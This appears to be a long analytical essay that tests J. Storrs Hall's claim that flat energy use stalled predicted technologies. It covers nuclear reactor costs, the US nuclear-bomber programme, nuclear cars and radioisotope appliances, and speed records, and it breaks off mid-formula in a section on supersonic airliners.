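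In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and later shots produced more than 8. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, plans to start up a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets in 2027. As of 2026 no fusion machine supplies electricity to a grid, and a commercial one would also have to breed its own tritium and withstand years of neutron damage. Even if it did both, it would mainly save on fuel, which has always been a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Construction costs would remain, and a fusion plant is unlikely to be cheaper to build than a fission plant.

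### The Henry Adams curve

Hall named the long rise in energy use the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noted in his autobiography that the world's coal output roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or about 7% growth a year. In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), Hall splits this 7% into about 3% from population growth, 2% from greater efficiency, and 2% from more energy per person. His curve for the United States shows only the growth in energy per person.

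Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) describes energy use per person as growing steadily at about 2% a year until around 1970. *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* (2023), a blogger's review, puts the end of that growth in the late 1970s, with a plateau at about 10 kilowatts per person. That figure is the average rate of all energy use, including factories, vehicles and heating, not just electricity. Both dates fit the data, because use per person peaked in 1973, dipped after the first oil crisis, recovered to about the same level by 1979, and has mostly drifted downwards since.

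If the plateau of 10 kilowatts had instead kept growing at 2% from 1973, the figure for 2024 would be

$$10 \times 1.02^{51} \approx 27\ \text{kilowatts}$$

The US Energy Information Administration's figures for 2024 show Americans using about 94 quadrillion British thermal units among 340 million people. That is 9.3 kilowatts each, about a third of what the trend implied. The official series puts the 1973 figure at between 11 and 12 kilowatts, a little higher than Hall's round number, and starting from there makes the gap slightly larger. Hall himself estimates the shortfall at 2.5 times, or 5 times if he fits the trend to fossil fuels alone. In a favourable review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson wrote that Americans would each be using about 30 times as much energy if the trend had continued. Fifty years of growth at 7% gives almost exactly that, so Hanson seems to have applied the growth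 rate of total energy to energy per person.

Hall also describes the trend as centuries long. The official historical estimates, which include firewood, put American energy use at about 3.4 kilowatts per person in 1850, and growth from then to the 1973 level averages only 1% a year. Hall concedes that most of the early energy was wood, but argues that it should count for little because it heated rooms badly and did almost no mechanical work. He refits the curve to fossil fuels and finds a remarkably good exponential in the Victorian period, though some of that growth was just coal replacing wood.

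A commenter on Hanson's review sees three plateaus in the graph instead of one trend, and the figures partly support this. Energy per person was slightly lower in 1940 than in 1920, then grew by about 1.8% a year until 1973. The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s were therefore extending a real trend, but energy per person had been growing at that rate for only two or three decades.

### Hall's ratings of the predictions

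The flattening alone does not show that energy held anything back, so Hall needs to link energy to the particular predictions that failed. According to *Book Review* (2022), a reader's summary of the 2021 edition, he lists 28 technologies that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein expected by about now. He rates each one's progress as a percentage of what they predicted and plots that rating against the technology's energy intensity.

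The global library, meaning everything that the internet and its search engines offer, gets 150% because it exceeded the forecasts. Industrial robots get 100%, home robots 90% and AI 80%, in ratings that date from the 2018 edition. Videophones and translating machines also did well. Moon bases, undersea cities and travel at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile came nowhere close. Hall concludes that the shortfall is "strongly correlated" with energy intensity. This would explain why writers with the same general optimism did well on some subjects and badly on others. Jason Crawford adds in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* that computing was the only technological revolution of the last fifty years that did not need more power than the technology of the 1970s could supply. (AI's data centres have since made this less true.)

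But Hall chose the predictions, the ratings and the energy estimates himself, and he already had a theory. His 90% rating for home robots shows how much the chart depends on these choices. In 2018 the typical home robot was a disc that vacuumed the floor. The rating is defensible for Asimov's forecast that robots would be "neither common nor very good", but another rater might reasonably have given 10% for the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. A household robot needs no more power than an ordinary appliance, so this one change would put a large failure at the low-energy end of the chart.

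Other cases don't fit neatly either. An undersea city may not need an unusual amount of energy, and its main difficulty may be that few people want to live there. Weather control months ahead failed because forecast errors grow too fast, and no amount of power would have fixed that. Communications satellites take a lot of energy to launch, but each one then relays signals for years on a little solar power, so the energy per call is tiny. Satellites therefore fit Hall's theory if he measures energy per unit of service, as he should, but they show how much a point's position depends on what the rater divides by.

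The high-energy end of the chart is also mostly transport and space travel. Machines that move people at high speed tend to be expensive to build and dangerous when they fail, and engineers can't test a new version every week. A correlation across 28 technologies can't separate the effects of these problems from the effect of energy use. The evidence does seem solid that the misses were concentrated in technologies that move heavy things a long way, which agrees with the poor results for transport and aerospace in Albright's independent scoring.

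### Growth without more energy

Cause and effect could also run the other way. People use energy because they own machines that need it. If flying cars and cheap supersonic airliners failed for some other reason, energy use per person would have flattened because nobody was flying them.

Smith's main objection in Asia Times is that people became richer anyway. Since 2000, US output per person has grown by 40% while energy use per person has fallen, and energy use per dollar of output has dropped by about 40%. Some of that drop is because factories moved abroad, but much of it comes from better machines and from spending on things that need little energy, such as health care and software. Smith thinks there may be no limit to how far energy use per dollar can fall.

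Supporters of Hall reply that efficiency was also improving before 1970, so Americans used to get both greater efficiency and more energy every year and now get only greater efficiency. Freethink's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* makes this argument and calls it implausible that efficiency explains the whole gap between the old curve and actual use. This is a good argument that the flattening did some harm, but it doesn't show that the harm was large. Output per person in the United States grew by roughly 2.5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and by a little under 2% a year from 1973 to 2019. If losing two percentage points of energy growth had reduced income growth by two points, incomes would have hardly grown after 1973. The actual slowdown was well under one point, and energy is only one of many proposed explanations for it.

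Oil prices provide a more direct test. If high prices were what limited energy use, growth should have resumed when energy became cheap again. Oil became expensive in 1973 and again in 1979, but the price collapsed in 1986, and by 1998 a barrel cost about as much, after inflation, as it had in 1970. Yet energy use per person rose by only about 10% between 1986 and 2000, or less than 0.7% a year. Price did matter, but growth did not return to its earlier rate when oil became cheap again. Hall could fairly answer that his forecasters needed energy much cheaper than oil had ever been, and that only nuclear power could have supplied it.

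### What reactors cost

Hall believes that nuclear power would have done this if regulators had let it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* follows his argument from stagnant technology back to flat energy use, from there to the failure to adopt nuclear power, and finally to excessive regulation, which Hall blames on a cultural turn against using energy at all. He calls this attitude "ergophobia". In the 1950s and 1960s the cost of reactors was falling by about 25% with each doubling of capacity. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the *Calvert Cliffs* case that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess the environmental impact of new plants, and the commission suspended licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules. Hall also objects that regulators limit the public's exposure to a hundredth of the lowest dose with a firmly established link to cancer. (That link is very hard to detect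 at low doses, so failing to establish it doesn't prove that such doses are harmless.)

Delays make a nuclear plant more expensive because its owner pays interest while the unfinished plant earns nothing. A plant took about 7 years to build in 1971 and 12 in 1980, and the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that the extra five years roughly doubled its cost. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the 2018 edition of Hall's book in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (Bayesian Investor, 2018), looked for a technical problem that might have hit the industry around 1970 and found nobody who argued for one. He concluded that the cause was avoidable and probably political, but thought Hall had decided too quickly what was to blame.

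American reactor costs started rising too early to fit the simplest version of Hall's story. According to Astral Codex Ten, costs took off after President Carter created the Department of Energy in 1977. But in 2016 Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected construction costs for reactors around the world and found that American costs had already turned upwards for reactors begun in the late 1960s. Among those begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, costs nearly tripled over the period. The Department of Energy therefore can't have been the original cause, but regulation may still have contributed, because these reactors were still under construction when the rules tightened in the 1970s.

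The earlier fall in costs may also be partly an illusion. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices to get the market started, and they lost a great deal of money because the plants cost more to build than the utilities paid.

In a 2020 study, Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined which costs of building American reactors had risen. Much of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects also got far less done per hour than the industry had assumed. Regulation could still account for some of this indirectly, for example if crews had to wait for inspections and redesigns.

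Reactor costs have followed different paths in countries whose governments were friendlier to nuclear power. France built a standardised fleet with strong state support and has got most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s, but its later reactors cost more than its first ones. South Korea's costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, so rising costs are not inevitable. China builds at perhaps \$2,500 per kilowatt, though according to Asia Times its reactor costs have not fallen since 2010. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly \$35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or about \$16,000 per kilowatt. On the same assumptions as before (8% a year and running 90% of the time), construction adds about 16 cents to each kilowatt-hour from Vogtle and about 2.5 cents in China.

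Hall is probably right that the United States could have had much cheaper nuclear power than it got. But at Chinese costs, a reactor's electricity would still cost something like 4 to 5 cents a kilowatt-hour at the power station, including fuel and operation. That is competitive with coal but not too cheap to meter. To get close to Strauss's prediction, the 25% fall per doubling would have had to continue for about four more doublings, cutting costs by another two thirds. That might have happened, but this is itself an extrapolation from a couple of decades of data in an industry whose early prices were partly below cost, and large projects assembled on site have rarely become cheaper at anything like that rate.

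Smith also points out that electricity costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour in France and 18 cents in the United States. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because household prices include taxes and the cost of the grid, and German households pay considerably more than French ones. France's energy use is stronger evidence. France built the reactors that Hall wishes the United States had built, but it uses no more energy per person now than it did in the early 1970s, and ergophobia in Washington can't explain that.

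Smith agrees with Hall that the United States overregulated nuclear power, though he puts more of the blame on people who oppose any construction near their homes. He disagrees with Hall about what to do now. In Noahpinion's *let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, he argues that nuclear power has not got worse since 1980 but that solar panels and batteries have become far better. Hall's book dismisses solar power as too expensive for what civilisation needs. That judgment now looks wrong, because China can build reactors fairly cheaply and is still adding solar much faster. If solar power makes electricity very cheap, we will learn how much of the predicted mid-century future depended on cheap energy. This won't test the many forecasts that needed a compact power source on board a vehicle, because solar farms are stationary.

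## Nuclear power in aircraft, cars and appliances

Many forecasters in the 1950s expected reactors to keep getting smaller. Engineers had gone from the first experimental pile in 1942 to a submarine in about twelve years, and aircraft, cars and household appliances looked like the next steps. A car that burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year would have needed less than half a gram of uranium instead. The difficulty was the weight of the shielding needed to protect people near the reactor.

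### Why a small reactor needs a thick shield

A running reactor gives off gamma rays and neutrons. Dense materials such as lead absorb the gamma rays, while water and other materials rich in hydrogen are best at slowing the neutrons. Without a shield, even a 100-kilowatt reactor would give someone two metres away a fatal dose within a minute.

Each layer of shielding absorbs a fixed fraction of the radiation that reaches it, so the dose falls roughly exponentially with thickness. If a thickness $t$ cuts the dose rate to a tenth, a shield of thickness $x$ cuts it from $D_0$ to

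$$D = D_0 \times 10^{-x/t}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = t \log_{10}\frac{D_0}{D}$$

The unshielded dose rate $D_0$ is proportional to the reactor's power, so the shielding thickness needed depends on the logarithm of the power. Because each layer of shielding cuts the dose rate tenfold, a reactor with a thousandth of the power needs only three fewer layers.

The table gives rough figures for the shielding needed to protect a person who spends a few hundred hours a year two metres away. The figures are for a hollow lead sphere, assuming that each 5 centimetres of lead cuts the gamma rays tenfold. The hollow is 150 centimetres across for the largest reactor and 50 centimetres for the other two. Real shields would weigh more because they would also have to block neutrons, which these figures leave out.

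| Reactor's heat output | Reduction needed | Thickness of lead | Weight of lead | Lead per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts (large bomber) | 10 billion times | 50 cm | 72 tonnes | 0.7 kg |
| 100 kilowatts (small car) | 10 million times | 35 cm | 9.5 tonnes | 95 kg |
| 10 kilowatts (vacuum cleaner) | 1 million times | 30 cm | 7 tonnes | 710 kg |

The car's reactor has a thousandth of the bomber's power, but its shield must be 70% as thick. The shield weighs much less because it surrounds a smaller core, but it still needs more than a hundred times as much lead per kilowatt. The core also has a minimum size, because a compact reactor needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction, even if it only powers a vacuum cleaner.

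Reactors therefore suit large vehicles, especially submarines. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, displaced about 4,000 tonnes under water, so it could have carried several hundred tonnes of shielding, with buoyancy supporting the weight. An aircraft has to generate lift for every tonne, which creates drag and so requires more thrust and a more powerful reactor. Even so, there was a case for a very large nuclear bomber. The American B-36 could take off at about 186 tonnes, and much of that was fuel that a nuclear version could leave behind. But shielding, unlike fuel, does not get lighter during a flight.

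### The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme

The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 to 1961. When the work stopped, nobody had built a prototype or flown an aircraft on nuclear power, according to the General Accounting Office's audit for Congress, *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963). The office put the total cost at about $1,040 million, nearly all of it split between the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission.

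The attraction of nuclear aircraft was their range. *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962), General Electric's own summary of its work, describes a final engine design meant to fly about 500,000 miles before refuelling, roughly a hundred times as far as a comparable ordinary aircraft. But plentiful fuel does not make an aircraft fast, because a jet's performance depends on how hot the air in its engine gets. Burning fuel heats the air from within in an ordinary jet, while the heat in a nuclear jet comes from solid fuel elements, which have to be hotter than the air and still hold together. Thornton and Rothstein concluded that nuclear engines could generally approach the performance of chemical ones but not exceed it.

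To save weight, the Fairchild company, which ran the first feasibility studies, recommended dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew compartment. Radiation that leaves the side of a reactor can reach the crew only by bouncing off air or the fuselage, and it loses energy on the way, so a thinner layer around the crew can stop it. But the divided shield left intense radiation around the rest of the aircraft, and engineers had to test whether tyres, oils, insulation and electronics could survive it.

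In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an independent review, the Lexington Project. Its findings were mixed, though people often remember them as a warning. GAO summarises the review as finding a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight would succeed, given enough money and competent people. Thornton and Rothstein add that it predicted subsonic flight in about 15 years at a cost of well over a billion dollars. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers*, the review also warned that newer technology would probably make such aircraft obsolete. The same article lists J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, among physicists who thought the idea close to lunacy, though this account is second-hand and undated. The review's cost estimate was, if anything, too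 low, since the programme spent that much without achieving nuclear-powered flight.

From 1951, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney worked on rival engines. General Electric chose the direct cycle, in which the compressor pushes air through the hot reactor, then through the turbine and out of the back. This is simple, but any radioactive material that leaks from the fuel goes out with the exhaust. Pratt & Whitney chose the indirect cycle, in which a liquid (eventually molten metal) carries heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heats the air through radiators in the engine.

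The choice also affected the shield's weight. Air carries heat away poorly, so a direct-cycle reactor needs a large surface to heat the air, which makes the core big and the shield around it heavy. Liquid metal allows a smaller core and a lighter shield. But when the Atomic Energy Commission compared the two designs in November 1959, it noted that nobody had used Pratt & Whitney's chosen coolant in a reactor, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that the company had never built or operated a reactor. The commission decided it couldn't yet choose between the designs.

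The part of the programme that people remember best is the NB-36H, a B-36 that carried a working reactor. The aircraft company Convair rebuilt a bomber that a tornado had damaged. It put a one-megawatt reactor weighing 35,000 pounds (16 tonnes) in the rear bomb bay, as far as possible from the crew, who sat in a new nose section lined with lead and rubber that weighed nearly 12 tons. The aircraft made 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957, and the reactor was running for 89 of the 215 hours in the air. On every flight, ordinary engines did all the work of propulsion. The purpose was to test the shielding and to see what radiation did to the aircraft. A second aircraft followed to measure radiation, and a third carried parachutists who would seal off the site if the bomber crashed. (Smithsonian magazine says that General Electric built the reactor, but GAO credits Convair.)

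The NB-36H's reactor and crew section together weighed about 27 tonnes, and the reactor's output of one megawatt was far too little to fly the aircraft. General Electric later needed a reactor of up to 35 megawatts to run two J47 jet engines on the ground. The NB-36H had four J47s and six large piston engines.

The ground tests went fairly well. In January 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine on nuclear heat alone, apparently for the first time, and the test reactor later ran for about 150 hours at full power. This showed that a reactor could drive a jet engine, but the reactor sat inside a large shield tank that the company had not designed to aircraft standards, so the tests did not address the problem of weight.

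### Why the bomber never flew

On 28 March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to end the programme. He said the chance of a militarily useful aircraft "in the foreseeable future is still very remote", and that reaching the first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars.

GAO mainly criticised the programme's management. It counted eight successive objectives between April 1952 and the end of the programme, one of which lasted only about two months. The Air Force first planned a demonstration flight in a modified B-36, but Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled it in 1953. According to *History in Two*, a short account by the Air Force historian Waid, Wilson thought such flights were worthless unless the aircraft was the prototype of an actual weapon. In late 1954 the Air Force asked for such a weapon, a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and burn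 ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash over enemy territory. The Pentagon cancelled the bomber in December 1956. The programme then went through a period with no plans to fly, followed by new flight plans, a proposal for a missile-carrying aircraft that would stay in the air for days, and finally a return to reactor research.

GAO concluded that a project this large and complex can't reach its goal efficiently unless its objectives stay fairly stable. It listed about $17 million worth of facilities that the programme hardly used or never used for their intended purpose, including an $8 million building in Idaho that became a storeroom.

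Those facilities account for less than 2% of the total cost. The repeated delays presumably did more damage, but GAO did not think anyone could measure the damage precisely, and it did not examine whether the changes of plan were justified. The Air Force replied that the goal had changed because estimates of what was technically possible kept changing. This seems right for the supersonic bomber. The head of the joint project office later explained that, once engineers began the detailed design, the limits of the available materials made the aircraft heavier than they wanted and its dash too short. The objectives therefore changed partly because of the weight problem. The 1953 cancellation is better evidence for GAO's explanation, because it stopped a test aircraft that did not need to perform well.

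Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, made nearly the opposite criticism in July 1959. He thought that the programme had spent too much on getting into the air quickly and too little on a better reactor. As a result, he wrote, it was still at least four years from flying with an engine that "can just barely fly". (Smithsonian magazine attributes this verdict to GAO, which was quoting York.)

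General Electric disagreed. Thornton and Rothstein say that the programme ended mainly because the military had no specific requirement for the aircraft, and that the engine was on schedule for a ground test in late 1962 and for flight in a prototype military aircraft in 1965. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but in 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers also judged it possible to build a direct-cycle engine good enough to fly an experimental aircraft.

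The United States could probably have flown some kind of nuclear-powered aircraft in the 1960s, but the military had less and less reason to want one. A Pentagon study found that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over ordinary ones, and by 1961 long-range missiles were taking over the role of reaching distant targets. There was also no obvious place to fly a nuclear aircraft. In 1957 a committee on hazards advised against any nuclear-powered test flight over the continental United States that could release significant radioactivity in a crash, and the Atomic Energy Commission then refused to let the Air Force use its Idaho test station as a base.

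The Soviet Union provides a rough check on these explanations. It also flew a reactor in a bomber, a modified Tu-95, without using it for propulsion, and then gave up. It did not have the Pentagon's committees and budget reviews, so American mismanagement is unlikely to be the main reason that neither country got a nuclear bomber. Weight and the limits of heat-resistant materials restricted the aircraft's performance. Missiles and better conventional bombers then raised the standard it had to meet. Steadier management might have produced a nuclear-powered flight, but probably not an aircraft that the Air Force would have kept.

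### The nuclear car and the nuclear vacuum cleaner

In 1958 Ford presented a three-eighths scale model of the Nucleon, a nuclear-powered car. A capsule between two booms at the back would hold the reactor core, and drivers could swap it for another. Ford suggested a range of 5,000 miles or more between changes, which would require fissioning about half a gram of uranium. In its publicity, Ford openly assumed that reactors and their shielding would one day become much smaller and lighter. It therefore knew that size and weight were the constraint and expected somebody to solve the problem, though the model was mostly a styling exercise and Ford never built a working version.

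Reactors could get smaller, but there was much less room to make their shielding lighter. A material's ability to stop most of a reactor's gamma rays depends mainly on the number of electrons in their path, which is roughly proportional to the mass of the material there. A square metre of wall that cuts this radiation tenfold weighs about half a tonne, whether it is made of lead or concrete. Lead is still better because a thinner shield can sit closer to the core and cover a smaller area. But no new material was likely to shield as well at a tenth of the weight.

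The methods that helped the bomber would not have worked for a car either. A bomber's crew sits many metres from the reactor, and moving ten times as far away cuts the radiation a hundredfold, as much as two tenfold layers of shielding would. The crew is also all on one side of the reactor, so the designers could put most of the shielding there. A car has passengers a metre or two away and pedestrians all around. The 9.5 tonnes of lead in the table would weigh more than five ordinary cars, and that doesn't include protection from neutrons. The shield would also have to survive crashes, which are common.

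Collections of bad predictions often quote Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum cleaner company, as saying that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality within ten years. They usually cite the *New York Times* of 10 June 1955. If he meant vacuum cleaners running on electricity from nuclear plants, he was right within three years, because the Shippingport reactor in Pennsylvania began supplying the grid in December 1957. A vacuum cleaner with its own reactor would have needed about seven tonnes of lead shielding. Its reactor would produce 10 kilowatts of heat instead of the 100 kilowatts needed for a car, but this would make the shielding only 5 centimetres thinner.

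### Asimov's radioisotope batteries

A radioisotope battery contains no reactor. Its unstable atoms give off heat as they decay at a fixed rate, and a converter with no moving parts turns some of the heat into electricity. Asimov predicted in 1964 that the appliances of 2014 would have no cords because they would run on such batteries. He thought the isotopes would be cheap by-products of the many fission plants he expected.

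The heat from each gram of an isotope is

$$q = \frac{\ln 2}{T} \cdot \frac{N_A}{M} \cdot E$$

where $T$ is the half-life, $M$ is the mass of one mole in grams, $N_A$ is the number of atoms in a mole, and $E$ is the heat from each decay. For plutonium-238, with a half-life of 88 years and 5.6 million electronvolts per decay, this gives 0.57 watts per gram. Strontium-90, which really is a common by-product of fission, gives about 0.95 watts once its short-lived decay product is included.

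The converters on spacecraft turn about 6% of the heat from radioactive decay into electricity. At that efficiency, a 1,000-watt appliance would need nearly 17 kilowatts of heat, which takes 29 kilograms of plutonium-238 or about 18 kilograms of strontium-90. Nobody can switch off radioactive decay, so the appliance would heat the house day and night, as much as about eight portable heaters would.

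The supply of suitable isotopes is far too small. The US Department of Energy has been aiming to make 1.5 kilograms of plutonium-238 oxide a year for space missions, and at that rate one appliance would use about two decades of production. Strontium-90 is more plentiful, but a large nuclear power station produces only about 18 kilograms of it a year. Even if somebody extracted all of it from the world's spent fuel, each year's production would run only a few hundred 1,000-watt appliances.

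A sensible designer would use a small radioactive source to charge an ordinary battery. A vacuum cleaner that runs for an hour a week uses an average of only 6 watts, which roughly 100 grams of strontium-90 could provide. The world's reactors could then produce enough strontium-90 for about 60,000 vacuum cleaners a year. Asimov expected far more nuclear power than the world built, but even ten times as many reactors would have supplied only a small share of households.

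A hundred grams of strontium-90 is also dangerous to keep at home. The Soviet Union used strontium generators in remote lighthouses and radio stations, and later lost track of some of them. In December 2001 three men collecting firewood in Georgia found two abandoned sources, each originally containing about 250 grams, and used them to keep warm overnight. All three suffered severe radiation injuries, and one died.

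The underlying problem is that these isotopes hold a lot of energy but release it slowly. A kilogram of plutonium-238 gives off about 50,000 times as much energy over its life as burning a kilogram of petrol, but its output never exceeds about 570 watts. Asimov was right that some appliances would lose their cords, but the cordless vacuum cleaners sold by 2014 used lithium-ion batteries. These hold very little energy by comparison, but they can release it within minutes and recharge from a socket.

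Radioisotopes work well in machines that need little power for a long time and whose batteries are hard to replace. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977 with about 470 watts of electricity each, were still sending data more than 45 years later. The *Curiosity* rover on Mars started with 4.8 kilograms of plutonium oxide, which gave it about 110 watts. From 1970 surgeons implanted pacemakers that ran on a fraction of a gram of plutonium. A pacemaker needs less than a thousandth of a watt, and changing its battery means an operation. Surgeons had largely stopped implanting the plutonium models by the late 1980s, because lithium batteries lasted long enough and avoided worries about what happened to the plutonium after the patient died.

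## Speed and spaceflight after the trend ended

A nuclear bomber would have flown further than an ordinary one, but no faster. The top speed of piloted flying machines followed a separate trend, rising about 800-fold between the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and the Apollo 10 mission in 1969. Nobody has broken Apollo 10's record since.

### Record speeds from 1903 to 2026

The table lists some official and unofficial records, with the latest crewed Moon flight for comparison. The last column gives the speed on a line of constant growth between the 1903 and 1969 figures, at 10.7% a year, or a doubling every 6.8 years.

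| Year | Craft | Propulsion | Speed (mph) | Constant growth (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | Propeller | 31 | 31 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Propeller | 127 | 85 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Propeller | 267 | 235 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 469 | 1,190 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 | 2,180 |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 | Rocket | 891 | 2,670 |
| 1956 | Bell X-2 | Rocket | 2,094 | 6,650 |
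| 1961 | Vostok 1 | Rocket | about 17,500 | 11,000 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 | Rocket | 24,791 | 24,791 |
| 2026 | Artemis II | Rocket | 24,664 | 8 million |

The line is

$$v(t) = 31 \times 2^{(t-1903)/6.84}\ \text{mph}$$

It gives 8 million miles an hour for 2026, more than 1% of the speed of light, and reaches the speed of light in about 2070. The Technium reproduces a similar chart that George Whitesides showed while he ran the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic. He noted that speeds had levelled off in recent decades, but that they would reach the speed of light by 2060 if the old tenfold gains resumed.

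The crew of Artemis II flew round the Moon in April 2026. NASA put their top speed on the way back at 24,664 mph, and Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield* reports that this was 130 mph short of the 1969 record. Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. IFLScience's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records* gives 394,736 mph for the Parker Solar Probe, which gained most of that speed by falling towards the Sun. Even that speed is only about a twentieth of what the trend implies.

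### The Air Force curve and the Moon landing

In May 1961, G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", excerpted online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 2011). Stine writes that in 1953 members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted record speeds to convince people that spaceflight was coming. Their curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and escape speed shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and sent a probe out of Earth orbit in January 1959.

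The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* retells the story from a book by Damien Broderick and treats it as a striking success for trend extrapolation. The story calls for some caution because Stine described the forecast more than three years after Sputnik, when the outcome was already known, and he was working closely with a former chief of the office that had supposedly made it.

A constant growth rate can't have produced the 1957 date. A line from the Wright Flyer to the official jet record of 1953, which was 755 mph, reaches orbital speed in about 2002. If the last point is instead the Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) that rocket planes reached at around that time, the date is about 1988. The Air Force officers must have drawn a curve whose growth rate itself kept rising. One formula for such a curve is

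$$v(t) = \frac{A}{(T - t)^n}$$

where $A$ and $n$ set its height and steepness. Every time the remaining time $T - t$ halves, the speed grows by the same factor, so the speed becomes infinite at date $T$. Somebody who can adjust all three numbers has a lot of freedom over where the curve goes next.

Stine kept extending the curve and concluded that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He admitted he had no idea how, but inferred that a major breakthrough must be due within a few years. By the same method, he expected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, calls the speed forecast deeply flawed, though he recommends the article as an early statement of the idea that technological progress will accelerate without limit.

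The curve did give a more accurate forecast than the experts of early 1958. According to the editor's introduction to Stine's excerpt, a planetarium director predicted a manned trip to the Moon in about 2000, and scientists whose opinions were pooled by *Look* magazine put it in the 1990s. But by January 1960 *Look* had changed its estimate to between 1967 and 1969. Experts who could see the new space programmes therefore got the date right without needing a curve that went to infinity.

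The landing also depended on a political decision. Kennedy committed the United States to it in May 1961, and Congress funded it. Major Joseph Martino, an Air Force forecaster, used this decision in Air University Review (1969) as an example of what trend extrapolation can't handle. He argued that when a government deliberately changes the resources devoted to a technology, the past rate of progress is little guide to what happens next.

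### Propellers, jets and rockets

Martino also explained how a series of different machines can produce one smooth trend. Each machine tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow early progress, then rapid improvement, then a plateau as it approaches some natural limit. If a better machine arrives soon after each plateau begins, a line drawn over the tops of the S-curves keeps rising. Forecasters call this line an envelope curve. They can extend it without knowing what the next machine will be, but the extension is useful only if there is one.

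Propellers reached their limit first. The tip of a propeller blade spins while moving forward with the aircraft, so it reaches the speed of sound well before the aircraft does, and shock waves then waste much of the engine's power. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft was 469 mph in 1939. In 2017 a heavily modified wartime fighter reached 532 mph, only 13% more after 78 years.

A jet has no such blades in the open air, but it has to slow the incoming air before burning fuel in it, and slowing air heats it. If the outside air has an absolute temperature $T$ and the aircraft flies at Mach number $M$, the air brought to rest has a temperature of

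$$T_0 = T\,(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

At high altitude $T$ is about 217 kelvin, so the formula gives an air temperature of about 120°C at Mach 2 and about 420°C at Mach 3.3. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the jet speed record at roughly Mach 3.3 in 1976 and still holds it. At Mach 6 the air heats to about 1,500°C before the engine has burned any fuel. Engines that let the air keep moving at supersonic speed avoid some of this heating. An uncrewed NASA aircraft used one to reach 6,755 mph in 2004, but only for about ten seconds.

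Rockets avoid the intake problem by carrying their own oxygen, which requires huge tanks. Hallion's *Hypersonic Power Projection* (2022) contrasts these tanks, in its opening pages, with the long and so far unsuccessful search for a reusable air-breathing craft that can fly at such speeds.

The next step would have needed an engine with much faster exhaust than a chemical rocket. Ion engines have exhaust that fast, but they push too weakly to launch anything from Earth's surface. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground and stopped in 1973 without flying one.

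There was also little reason to go faster. Anything that falls to Earth from a great distance arrives at close to escape speed, which just above the atmosphere is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2GM}{r}} \approx 11.1\ \text{km/s} \approx 24{,}800\ \text{mph}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Earth's mass and $r$ is the distance from its centre. Apollo 10 and Artemis II came home at almost the same speed, 57 years apart, because both came from the Moon. Breaking the record by much would take a trip to somewhere further away, such as Mars.

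In 1967 the aeronautical engineer F. H. Clauser complained that engineers were always too cautious in predicting speeds. They would "conjure up visions of a natural barrier ahead", he wrote in a National Academy of Sciences report excerpted in *Conservatives* (Clauser, 1967). He was right about the previous sixty years, but the last speed record for human travel was set two years later, in 1969.

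### Supersonic airliners

Airliners followed the speed trend until about 1960, then stayed at around 550 knots (630 mph) for the rest of the decade. Martino thought this was temporary. Flying just above the speed of sound is uneconomic because drag rises sharply there, but he expected a supersonic transport near Mach 3 to bring airliners back to the trend line. He added that extending the trend would no longer be justified if most of the public refused to accept supersonic flights over land.

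The main cost of going faster is fuel. An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight, and its drag is that weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio $L/D$. The fuel energy used per seat for each unit of distance is therefore

$$\frac{E}{d} = \frac{W}{\eta\,(L/D)}$$

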